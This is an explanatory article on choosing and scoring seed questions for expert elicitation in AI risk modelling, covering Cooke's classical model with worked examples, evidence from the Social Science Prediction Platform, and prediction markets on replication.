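# Forecasts of experiment results as seed questions for AI experts

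## What seed questions are and how experts are scored on them

Expert elicitation is a set of formal methods for turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured. They ask several experts the same questions, ask how uncertain each one is, and combine the answers. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize the practice in 1975. Analysts have since extended it from reactor safety to volcanology, public health, ecology and banking, and people who model the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too.

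A target question is the question an elicitation is meant to answer. In AI risk work, a typical target concerns uplift, the amount by which access to an AI system raises somebody's ability to do harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts consider a language model of a given capability and estimate each parameter in a model of some harm. No one can check such estimates while the decisions they inform are still in force. Some targets concern events ten or twenty years away, and others concern harms so rare that a decade without one would barely help distinguish an estimate of 1% a year from one of 3%. Others are counterfactual, such as how many attacks would have succeeded if the attackers had worked without AI. This problem is inherent to elicitation because analysts turn to experts when data are missing, which is when *The Role of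 Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using it.

An analyst therefore needs another way to decide how much weight to give each expert. Credentials and reputation are the usual basis, but a poor one. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication record but not with actual performance. Another basis is agreement with the group. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checked whether experts who strayed from the consensus on a ransomware scenario also reported more uncertainty. A close look at the replies did find some odd ones, including one expert's figure that was three times lower than the baseline the estimate should have started from, but experts can agree closely and all be wrong.

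*Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) defines seed questions, often called calibration questions, as items from the experts' field whose true values the analyst knows or will know but the experts do not. The analyst uses them to test each expert's stated uncertainty against the true values, to weight the experts in the combined answer, and to compare ways of combining their answers.

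Seed questions for a panel on AI can come from particular studies or from published statistics. An experiment item asks for the result of one study. Suppose researchers gave half of 200 volunteers a chatbot and the other half a search engine, then set everyone the same laboratory-planning task. The item would ask how many percentage points higher the chatbot group's success rate was. A trend item asks for a published figure on AI's development, such as the highest score any model will hold on a named mathematics benchmark on 31 December. A forecaster can make a reasonable estimate of the benchmark score by extrapolating from past scores. The trial's result depends on how people use the chatbot, how hard the task is and how well the comparison group can do without the chatbot, so different experts may well score best on the two kinds of item.

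### Choosing seeds

The best-known method of scoring experts on seeds is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. His procedures sort seeds by time and by subject. A prediction is about a value that does not yet exist when the expert answers, and a retrodiction is about an existing value that the expert has not seen. The subject may be the expert's own field or an adjacent one where the expert can still make an educated guess. Hanea and Nane (2021) rate the four combinations in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. The table gives their ratings, with invented examples for a panel asked whether safety training will remove hidden harmful behaviour from future AI models.

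| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Own field | Most desirable. Result of a planned experiment on removing a deliberately planted behaviour from a current model | Reasonably desirable. Result of such an experiment that its authors already have and withhold until the panel has answered |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable. Result of a planned trial of an AI coding assistant | Last resort. Unpublished result of a finished psychology experiment |

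The distinction between prediction and retrodiction is less clear than the table suggests. Hanea and Nane count a question asked in November 2019 about unvaccinated children in Europe in 2015–2018 as a prediction, because the official report was due that December. But the period had already ended, so by the strict definition the question is a retrodiction. Questions about finished but unpublished experiments are ambiguous in the same way. For scoring, whether the value already exists probably matters less than whether anyone on the panel could have had access to it.

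Seed questions also vary in how closely their subject matches that of the target question. When biologists needed to know what the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* would do to the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*, the pairing was new and there were no data on it, so the analysts wrote seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Much of AI risk presents the same problem, because the system in the target question does not exist yet and the seeds have to be about related systems.

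Every kind of seed question must meet four requirements. The experts must not know the answer, the analyst must be able to obtain it, the question must require the same judgement as the target question, and the answers must distinguish good experts from bad ones.

Hanea and Nane warn against giving experts briefing packs that contain the answers to seeds. If the elicitation is remote and the seeds are retrodictions, they want a facilitator with the expert, at least over video. If all the seeds are predictions, the facilitator isn't needed for this purpose, because there are no answers to look up yet. A good seed is one for which a specialist can reason to a fairly narrow range but can't recall the number.

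Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that shows how an analyst can use seed questions whose answers no expert has yet. Nine experts gave ranges for thirteen seeds, including the commercial fish catch and the days of sport fishing in 2006. Two federal agencies later released those figures in their annual reports. The forty-one target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and in an imagined history in which ships had never brought foreign species into the lakes. The seeds were about as close to their targets as seeds can be, but no one can check the answers about the imagined history.

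Seed questions should test relevant judgement, which almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, do not. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored their students on technical questions. Colson and Cooke note that experts do no better than anyone else on general knowledge. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities move together.

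A seed question that every expert gets right doesn't help separate good experts from bad. Neither does a handful of seeds, whatever their quality, because of how the scores are calculated. Cooke originally advised using eight to ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen when the workshop lasts a day or more and there are no more than thirty-five target questions.

### The classical model step by step

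Cooke and two colleagues proposed the scoring method in 1988, and he described it in full in a 1991 book. It is called the classical model by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and tests how well the answers to the seed questions support it.

For each seed and target question, the expert gives three numbers, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These are called the 5% quantile, the 50% quantile (or median) and the 95% quantile. For the chatbot trial, an expert might give −2, 6 and 20 percentage points.

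These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers over many questions should fall in the four bins in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the answers are known, the analyst divides the number in each bin by the number of seeds, N, to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).

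Some mismatch is only luck. Colson and Cooke give a simple version of the calculation, with ten questions and only the outer limits in play. An expert with correct probabilities has a 7% chance of seeing three or more answers fall outside the 5-to-95 range, a 1% chance of seeing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of seeing five or more. The full method does the same for all four bins together. It measures the gap between observed and expected shares by their relative information:

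I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. The sum is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Multiplying it by 2N gives a test statistic. If the expert's probabilities are correct and the seeds are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three rather than four because the shares must add up to one). The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of this test, which is the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

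An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so a second score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and widens it by 10% at each end. The background is a flat distribution over that interval, which represents having no further knowledge. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the interval that the expert's four bins cover, the information score for the question is the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the bins. The expert's overall information score is the average across the seeds. If the widened interval runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1.

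An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy times their information score if their statistical accuracy reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The analyst divides each weight by the total so that the weights sum to one, then uses them to average the experts' distributions. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that without the cutoff, an expert might gain in the long run by stating something other than their true beliefs. The theory does not fix the cutoff's value, so the analyst tries the possible values, scores each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that does best.

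### Two invented experts

Suppose that experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. For A, one true answer falls below the 5% quantile, four between there and the median, four between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above that. For B, the counts are 5, 4, 1 and 0. Half of the true answers fall below B's 5% quantile, though B gave each only a 5% chance of doing so, and nine of the ten fall below B's median. B guesses too high, as a specialist might if they expect every intervention to work better than it does.

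| Bin | Expected share | A: observed share | A: s ln(s/p) | B: observed share | B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 1.151 |
| 5% quantile to median | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.4 | −0.047 |
| Median to 95% quantile | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.1 | −0.150 |
| Above 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.954 |

With N = 10, the multiplier is 20. A's statistic is about 0.89, with a p-value of about 0.83, and B's is about 19.1, with a p-value of about 0.0003. Almost all of B's penalty comes from the five answers in the lowest bin.

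Now suppose B's ranges are half as wide as A's, with information scores of 1.1 for B and 0.55 for A. A's weight before scaling is 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46, and B's is about 0.0003. B's higher information score doubles its weight, but that weight is still more than a thousand times smaller than A's. Without a cutoff, A gets over 99.9% of the weight in the combined answer, and with any cutoff between the two accuracy scores, it gets all of it.

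Gaps this large are common. In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that across 49 studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05, the conventional threshold in hypothesis testing, though most studies had at least one or two such experts.

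Small differences in score mean much less. A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten seeds, because the expected counts in the four bins are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, while the actual counts must be whole numbers. Hanea and Nane also invent two experts who differ only in four of their ten medians. One scores 0.83. The other, whose four medians were exactly right, scores 0.39, because an answer equal to the median is counted in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane add that with ten seeds the chi-square curve is a poor fit to the true distribution of the statistic, and they caution against reading much into the gap between two respectable scores.

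A poorly calibrated expert can also score well by luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. With ten seeds, this expert's calibration score falls below 0.05 in 54% of runs, and the expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. With five seeds, the figures are 36% and 24%. A panel with five seeds can exclude its worst members but will often misjudge the rest.

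### Yes-or-no questions

Many questions about AI concern events, such as whether a finding will replicate or whether a disaster will happen by 2040. The classical model suits these badly. Hanea and Nane cover only continuous quantities, because analysts have rarely used the model's version for events and because that version needs many more seed questions. They also rule out mixing the two kinds of question in one study. An analyst can often turn a question about an event into a count, such as how many of 1,000 attempts of a stated kind would succeed, and ask experts for quantiles of that count.

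The alternative is to keep the yes-or-no form and score each probability separately. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. In a 2013 paper, Cooke objects to such averages with an example about rain, using an equivalent score on which higher is better. Two forecasters each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. The first forecaster's percentages match the frequency of rain exactly. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong but score 0.835, against 0.665 for the first. Cooke considers this a fault in the method. It could also be considered a strength, since the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly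 and is more useful for predicting whether it will rain. Cooke's objection is stronger for AI risk estimates, where somebody will use the stated probability itself.

### What the method takes for granted

The chi-square step treats ten seeds as ten independent pieces of evidence, but seeds with a common cause provide less evidence than that. If one new AI model raises the scores on eight benchmarks, every panelist who failed to foresee that model misses eight seeds because of one error. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three social-science studies with related seeds, Calleo's baseline estimates were that 18–21 seeds were equivalent to only 11–13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind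 doesn't solve the problem, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. A rough correction replaces N in the formula with the effective number of independent seeds. If B's ten seeds were equivalent to five, B's statistic would halve and the p-value would rise from about 0.0003 to 0.02, which is still poor but no longer strong evidence of miscalibration. Benchmark scores are obvious candidates for this problem, but ten experiments on one AI model could have it too.

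The larger assumption is that accuracy on the seeds carries over to the target. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model, and they say nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. Some carry-over is plausible, because giving ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide is partly a general habit, and someone who overrates every treatment in the seeds may well overrate the next one. But a seed that resolves within months may not test the skills needed to judge a system ten years away. The combination's own score on the seeds can't settle this because, as the 2022 paper on material flow analysis objects, analysts learn little about other quantities by scoring the weights on the same questions that produced them. They can hold some seeds back and test the weights on those. Performance weights have shown a qualified advantage over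 equal ones in such tests, but the tests still only measure accuracy on seeds. Cooke knew of only a few studies in which the targets themselves later became observable.

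## Forecasts of social science experiments

To test whether accuracy on one question predicts accuracy on others, researchers need to compare the same people's forecasts of many studies with the results. Social scientists have kept a record of such forecasts since 2020. Most of the questions are about experiments, and forecasters answer them before the results are public.

### How the Social Science Prediction Platform works

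The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed a shared website for forecasts of research results in the journal *Science* in 2019. They gave three reasons. Readers interpret a new result in the light of what they already believe, so a record of earlier beliefs helps to show how surprising it is. Journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, but such a study is more interesting if experts had predicted a large one. And researchers who can test only one of ten interventions could use forecasts to choose it. At the time, according to BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*, there were no common standards for collecting forecasts and no repository for them. (BITSS is a research transparency initiative at Berkeley that supported the project.)

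On the resulting Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post short surveys about their own studies, and some pay the people who answer. In two examples from the platform's newsletters, one team wanted predictions of how laptop repair prices in four cities would differ depending on the script customers used, and another asked about the uptake and effects of an AI-driven mental health app in Mexico. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors whose study designs it has accepted to post them there before outcome data exist, and two foundations invite their grantees to do the same.

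A forecaster sees the study's title, authors, field and country, an abstract, the time the survey takes and its closing date. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) used the platform to collect forecasts about their own analysis of it. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, a ten-minute survey that closed on 8 August 2025, they asked visitors to predict how accurate the platform's forecasters had been. Anyone can answer without an account, but people who log in can compare their forecasts with the results once they are released.

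Results can take a while to arrive. When DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the first 100 projects, 66 had results, covering about 34,000 of some 53,000 forecasts. At that rate, an analyst who used pending experiments as seed questions would need to start with about fifteen to have results for ten.

The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) gives the rules for its leaderboard. For each numeric forecast, the site divides the gap between forecast and result by the outcome's baseline standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. This puts errors about prices and test scores on one scale. If a programme raised test scores by 0.1 standard deviations and a forecaster predicted 0.3, the error is 0.2. The average of these errors determines the forecaster's rank. A second measure compares forecasters with the average prediction on the same questions,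 which helps when some people have chosen harder studies. To be ranked on average error, a forecaster needs at least 10 numeric forecasts with reported results across at least 5 studies. The most active forecaster in August 2025 had made 647 predictions in 80 studies.

### Forecasts are too high but still informative

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Vivalt (2025) counts 1,482 key questions in these projects, or about 15 per project, with about 36 forecasts per question.

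On average, forecasters expected larger treatment effects than the experiments found. But the paper found the average forecast "quite predictive" of the actual effect. People can overestimate every effect and still know which ones are large. Vivalt advises anyone who collects such forecasts to shrink the effect sizes by about half. This is a large correction, since a forecast of twice the true effect is as far off as a forecast of no effect.

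Part of the excess may come from how questions are asked, since DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, got higher forecasts when they gave people sliders with wider bounds. Optimism also seems hard to reduce. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which researchers asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast the results of a field trial, and told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic, and hearing about the pilot made no difference. Self-declared experts in the area were particularly resistant to the news.

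Performance weights can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. If every expert overestimates, favouring those who overestimate least still gives a combined forecast that is too high. Analysts can also use seeds to estimate how much to correct the panel's forecasts. Suppose a panel's average forecasts for three trials are 10, 6 and 8 percentage points, and the results are 5, 2 and 5. The results add up to half the total of the forecasts, so the analyst could halve the panel's forecast for a fourth trial. DellaVigna and Vivalt build "optimal forecasts" on this principle, with extra weight on the more accurate predictions, and show how researchers can use them to design experiments with more statistical power. Three seeds are far too few for a stable correction, and the correction applies only to forecasts of treatment effects, not to forecasts of benchmark scores, for example.

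DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran an earlier and more controlled test in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 online workers did the same simple task under one of 18 conditions. Each condition had about 550 people, so the results were precise. The conditions differed by about a paragraph of instructions. Some offered more money, while others used nudges such as comparisons with other workers. The researchers showed academic experts the results of three conditions with different rates of pay and asked them to predict the average effort in the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

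The average of the 208 forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Most experts did better than the average forecast on several of the 15 conditions, but individual errors tended to cancel over the full set. Averaging the forecasts of five experts was already much more accurate than relying on one.

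Equal weighting gets the whole benefit of averaging. The classical model often loses that benefit because it gives all the weight to one or two experts, as in the Great Lakes study, and those experts then have to be good enough to make up for the loss.

### Sizes and rankings

DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. The PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The other groups had larger errors, and the online workers did much worse. But all the groups were about equally good at ranking the conditions. In every group, the average forecaster's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. Each group's pooled ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher, with 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the academics. The online workers had misjudged how hard people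 work on the task in general, which shifted all 15 of their forecasts in the same direction without changing the order.

If the forecasts and results are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 between them means picking the better of two conditions about 64% of the time, and 0.83 means about 82%.

Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, found 104 papers from 2015 or later in which people predicted the results of a social science study. They included a paper only if the researchers running the study collected the forecasts or helped to collect them, and if the forecasting could not affect the outcome. The papers cover more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. Evans and colleagues also had 242,556 individual forecasts from 39 studies.

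They then took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked whether the forecasts favoured the one that did better. They combined the forecasts in six ways: the mean, the median, the highest forecast, the lowest, the share of forecasters who preferred each policy, and the mean divided by the spread of the forecasts. Only some of these methods beat random guessing. Evans and colleagues list weak-to-moderate performance on certain tasks among the drawbacks of forecasting. The contrast with DellaVigna and Pope's 82% suggests that their experiment, which was well designed and showed forecasters three benchmark results, was an unusually favourable case.

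In one of their examples, researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and recorded how many people tried to return them. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for wallets with about $13 and 66% for wallets with about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the $94 wallets but got the ranking wrong, because people returned wallets more often when the wallets held more money. If a seed question had covered only the $94 wallets, the economists would have looked very accurate.

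So who scores well depends partly on whether the seed questions ask for the size of effects or the order of treatments. If the target question is how many percentage points a safeguard will take off some risk, seeds that only ask which of two treatments works better will not test for the error that separated the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study from the undergraduates, MBA students and online workers.

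### Which people forecast well

The usual credentials did little to predict forecasting accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were more accurate than non-academics, though they call the difference slight in one version of their paper. Expertise in the study's field did not increase accuracy. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations also did worse, though the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to be significantly more accurate. Having written a paper on the topic of a condition made no difference, and neither did familiarity with the pool of online workers.

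Field expertise may matter more for forecasting societal trends than for forecasting experiments. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella et al., 2023) found that scientists predicted trends better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. Specialists are more likely to know a trend's history, but a new experiment has no history, and knowledge of similar experiments may mislead them if the published ones exaggerate their effects.

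DellaVigna and Vivalt found higher accuracy in a panel of motivated repeat forecasters, but not in repeat forecasters generally. When the platform was recruiting a new panel, DellaVigna (2025) shared terms that offered members $400 a year and a $300 bonus for high accuracy. The motivated panel's higher accuracy could come from the money, the kind of person who applies, or both. If an analyst pays experts for accuracy on the seeds but not on the targets, the experts may work harder on the seeds.

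Forecasts from people who said they were confident tended to be less accurate. Vivalt traces this to a group of overconfident forecasters. In a made-up example, forecaster C usually misses by 0.1 standard deviations and rates their confidence between 2 and 4 out of 10, while forecaster D usually misses by 0.3 and rates theirs between 7 and 9. Each does slightly better on the questions where they feel surer, but nearly all the high ratings in the pooled data are D's, so higher confidence goes with larger errors. When DellaVigna and Vivalt compared each person's forecasts only with that person's other forecasts, confidence had a weak positive link with accuracy.

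So an analyst shouldn't give experts more weight because they sound sure. This favors the classical model over simpler schemes that reward narrow ranges, since D would score poorly on statistical accuracy after enough seed questions. However, in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, PhD students, MBA students and online workers who expected more of their forecasts to fall within 100 points of the result tended to be more accurate.

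### Accuracy in one study and in the next

Performance weights help only if some experts are consistently more accurate than others. If accuracy in one study were unrelated to accuracy in the next, the top scorers on the seed questions would only have been lucky. Concentrating the weight on them would discard the other experts' information without improving accuracy.

DellaVigna and Vivalt report that differences in accuracy between the platform's forecasters persist, with a "substantial" correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one study and in others. They also identify a group of "superforecasters", a term from geopolitical forecasting tournaments for people with top records, most of whom are not specialists. Mellers (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate over two years, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, rather than regressing towards the average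 as would be expected statistically. The platform's result extends this finding from world events to experiments.

How many seeds it takes to find the good forecasters depends on the strength of the correlation. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the relationship. Let r be the correlation between a person's accuracy on one item and on another, and let k be the number of items. Then

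R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

is the correlation to expect between a person's average accuracy on k items and their average on k other items. If R is near 1, the ranking on the seeds will hold up on new questions. If it is near 0, the ranking is mostly luck.

| Correlation between two items (r) | R with 5 items | R with 10 items | R with 20 items | R with 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
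| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

DellaVigna and Pope's experiment suggests which row applies. They used each person's error on one simple pay condition to predict that person's errors on the other conditions. An error 100 points smaller on the first condition went with errors 30 points smaller on the rest among non-experts, but only 9 points smaller among academic experts. If errors vary about as much on each condition, these figures roughly estimate r, which puts the non-experts in the bottom row and the academic experts just below the top one. Ten seeds would then separate good non-experts from bad ones fairly well, but about half of the differences in score among academic experts would be due to chance.

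These numbers are rough, and they come from items that all concern one task. Two conditions of one experiment have more in common than two unrelated studies do, so r between single questions from different studies is probably lower. But a typical project on the platform has about 15 questions, and averaging over them gives a steadier score than one answer does, which raises the correlation between whole studies. The leaderboard's minimum of 10 forecasts in 5 studies works as an entry requirement, but it is too low to show that the top forecaster is really better than the one in tenth place.

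Seeds should do more for a mixed panel than for ten specialists with similar training, whose scores may be so close that equal weights do about as well. DellaVigna and Pope used measures of effort, confidence and accuracy on a trial question to pick the most promising 20% of undergraduates and PhD students, then tested the selection on forecasts they hadn't used to make it. The chosen students were individually 15% more accurate than the academics, and online workers chosen in the same way matched the academics. The same procedure helped less among the academics themselves. DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model in which each forecaster sees the truth with some noise, and the amount of noise varies more among non-experts.

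Screening out the worst forecasters is easier than ranking the rest, and the platform's evidence on confidence suggests that it's worth doing. The overconfident people Vivalt describes were overconfident in study after study, so seed questions can detect them.

### What a platform record leaves open about AI researchers

The platform's forecasters are mostly academics predicting social science results, so the lack of any gain from field expertise is limited evidence for an analyst choosing a panel on AI. An economist can understand a psychologist's experiment well enough to guess the result, especially if the conditions differ by a paragraph of instructions. But a question about whether a training method will remove a hidden behaviour from a language model may be unintelligible without technical background, which could then matter a good deal. Even among AI researchers, a good record on the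 platform would show skill at predicting how people respond to letters, cash and advice. That skill is plausibly useful for forecasting an uplift trial, a randomized trial of how much access to AI changes what people can do, because the result depends on how the participants behave. It seems less relevant to experiments on the models themselves.

More than 4,700 people made the 53,298 forecasts, or about 11 each, which is fewer than the number of questions in an average project. Most of them can't have forecast many studies, so the evidence that accuracy lasts must come mainly from the minority who kept coming back. AI experts who agree to one afternoon of questions may have different motivations from that minority.

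The leaderboard also differs from the classical model in scoring single numbers rather than ranges. A person can be close to the truth on average and still give ranges that are much too narrow, and for estimates of rare harms the width of the range can matter more than its middle.

The choice of seeds also depends on whether forecasting accuracy carries over better between studies on similar topics than between unrelated ones. If it does, an analyst should make an effort to find AI safety experiments for a panel on AI safety; otherwise, any well-run trial will do. Vivalt said that the platform had received similar studies only by chance and that there was not yet enough information to tell. She hopes collaborations will soon supply sets of related projects.

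## Forecasts of whether published findings will replicate

Replication projects are more uniform than the Social Science Prediction Platform, which takes whatever studies its users are running. A team repeats dozens of published experiments. For each one, the team picks a key finding from the paper, plans a repeat that stays close to the original method, usually with more participants, and asks the original authors to comment on the plan. Other researchers forecast whether the finding will appear again before the outcome is public. Each forecast is therefore an experiment item with a yes-or-no answer, where "yes" normally means that the new experiment finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the old one.

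Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the forecasts from four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. In each project, researchers first stated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. They then bet on the same findings in a prediction market that stayed open for ten days to two weeks. They had access to the original papers, the replication plans and the effect size each replication could reliably detect.

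### From a bet to a probability

Suppose a contract pays 100 points if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects an average payout of 70 points, so they should buy at 60 and sell at 80. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. When trading stops, the price as a percentage is only approximately the group's probability, because it also depends on how much each trader can bet.

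A market with a few dozen traders often has no one on the other side of a bet, so the organizers let a formula act as the counterparty. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...*, set the price at

p = 100 × exp(s/b) / (exp(s/b) + 1)

where s is the number of contracts that traders have bought, minus the number they have sold, and b is a constant, here 50. With no trades the price is 50. Net purchases of 20 contracts raise it to 60, and net purchases of 50 raise it to 73.

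Survey answers can be scored with the Brier score alone, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the finding replicates, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the finding replicates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is the baseline for a forecaster with no information. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.) Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 70% expects an average score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%. Viganola and colleagues paid a randomly chosen participant $100 minus $100 times the squared error on one question, which would be $91 or $51 for a forecast of 70%.

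An analyst who wants to weight experts needs the survey forecasts, because a market produces one price for the whole group. A trader's profit also depends on when they traded as well as on what they knew.

### How often the forecasts are right

Gordon and colleagues counted a final price or an average survey answer of at least 50% as a forecast that the finding would replicate.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
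|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The gap between 73% and 66% could easily be chance. But the average distance between the probability and the outcome was reliably smaller for the markets (0.384) than for the surveys (0.423), partly because prices strayed further from 50% than survey averages did. In the economics row, both methods got 11 of the 18 findings right, but 11 findings replicated, so predicting that every finding would replicate would have done as well.

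The correlation with replication outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey averages. In their 2025 meta-analysis of social science forecasts, Evans and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found lower correlations of 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys, and the survey figure is too uncertain to rule out zero.

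Forecasters also overestimate how many findings will replicate. Across the 103 findings, the average market price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% replicated. Chandrashekar and colleagues also found overestimates, with forecasts of 70% and 65% and an actual rate of 57%. As a result, the markets were wrong more often when they predicted that a finding would replicate. About a third of the findings priced above 50% failed, while only three of the 31 priced below 50% replicated. Gordon and colleagues add that some of the failures may be false negatives, because two of the projects used samples large enough to detect the original effect but not a smaller one.

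The largest test so far comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began funding in 2019. Two teams collected forecasts from people. Replication Markets ran play-money markets with real prizes. Its invitation, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), offered prizes totalling more than $100,000 to an expected 500 forecasters. They would forecast 3,000 claims, and the organizers would pick about 200 of these at random for testing. The other team, repliCATS, put people into small groups. Each member studied a claim and gave a private estimate with reasons, saw the others' estimates, discussed the arguments on both sides and then gave a second private estimate.

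*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, by Fallon Mody and 33 co-authors, checks both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. The median share of findings classified correctly was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, a difference of about two findings. Both teams had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that for a random pair of one finding that replicated and one that failed, the forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher 76% of the time. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these use each team's best-performing metric.

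The two teams forecast 3,000 papers, so only about one in 80 contributed to the check. An analyst who uses replication questions as seeds should pick findings that a team has already committed to replicating. The 103 older findings are unsuitable because their results are public.

### What forecasters go by

The original p-value alone provides much of this accuracy. In Gordon and colleagues' data, findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. Predicting that only the first group will replicate is therefore right about 74% of the time for that group and 72% for the other, which is as good as the markets. The cutoff came from an earlier proposal to tighten the standard for significance, so it was not fitted to these data. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a statistical blog post, similarly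 concludes that simple rules do nearly as well as markets and are much easier to apply, though they still fail often.

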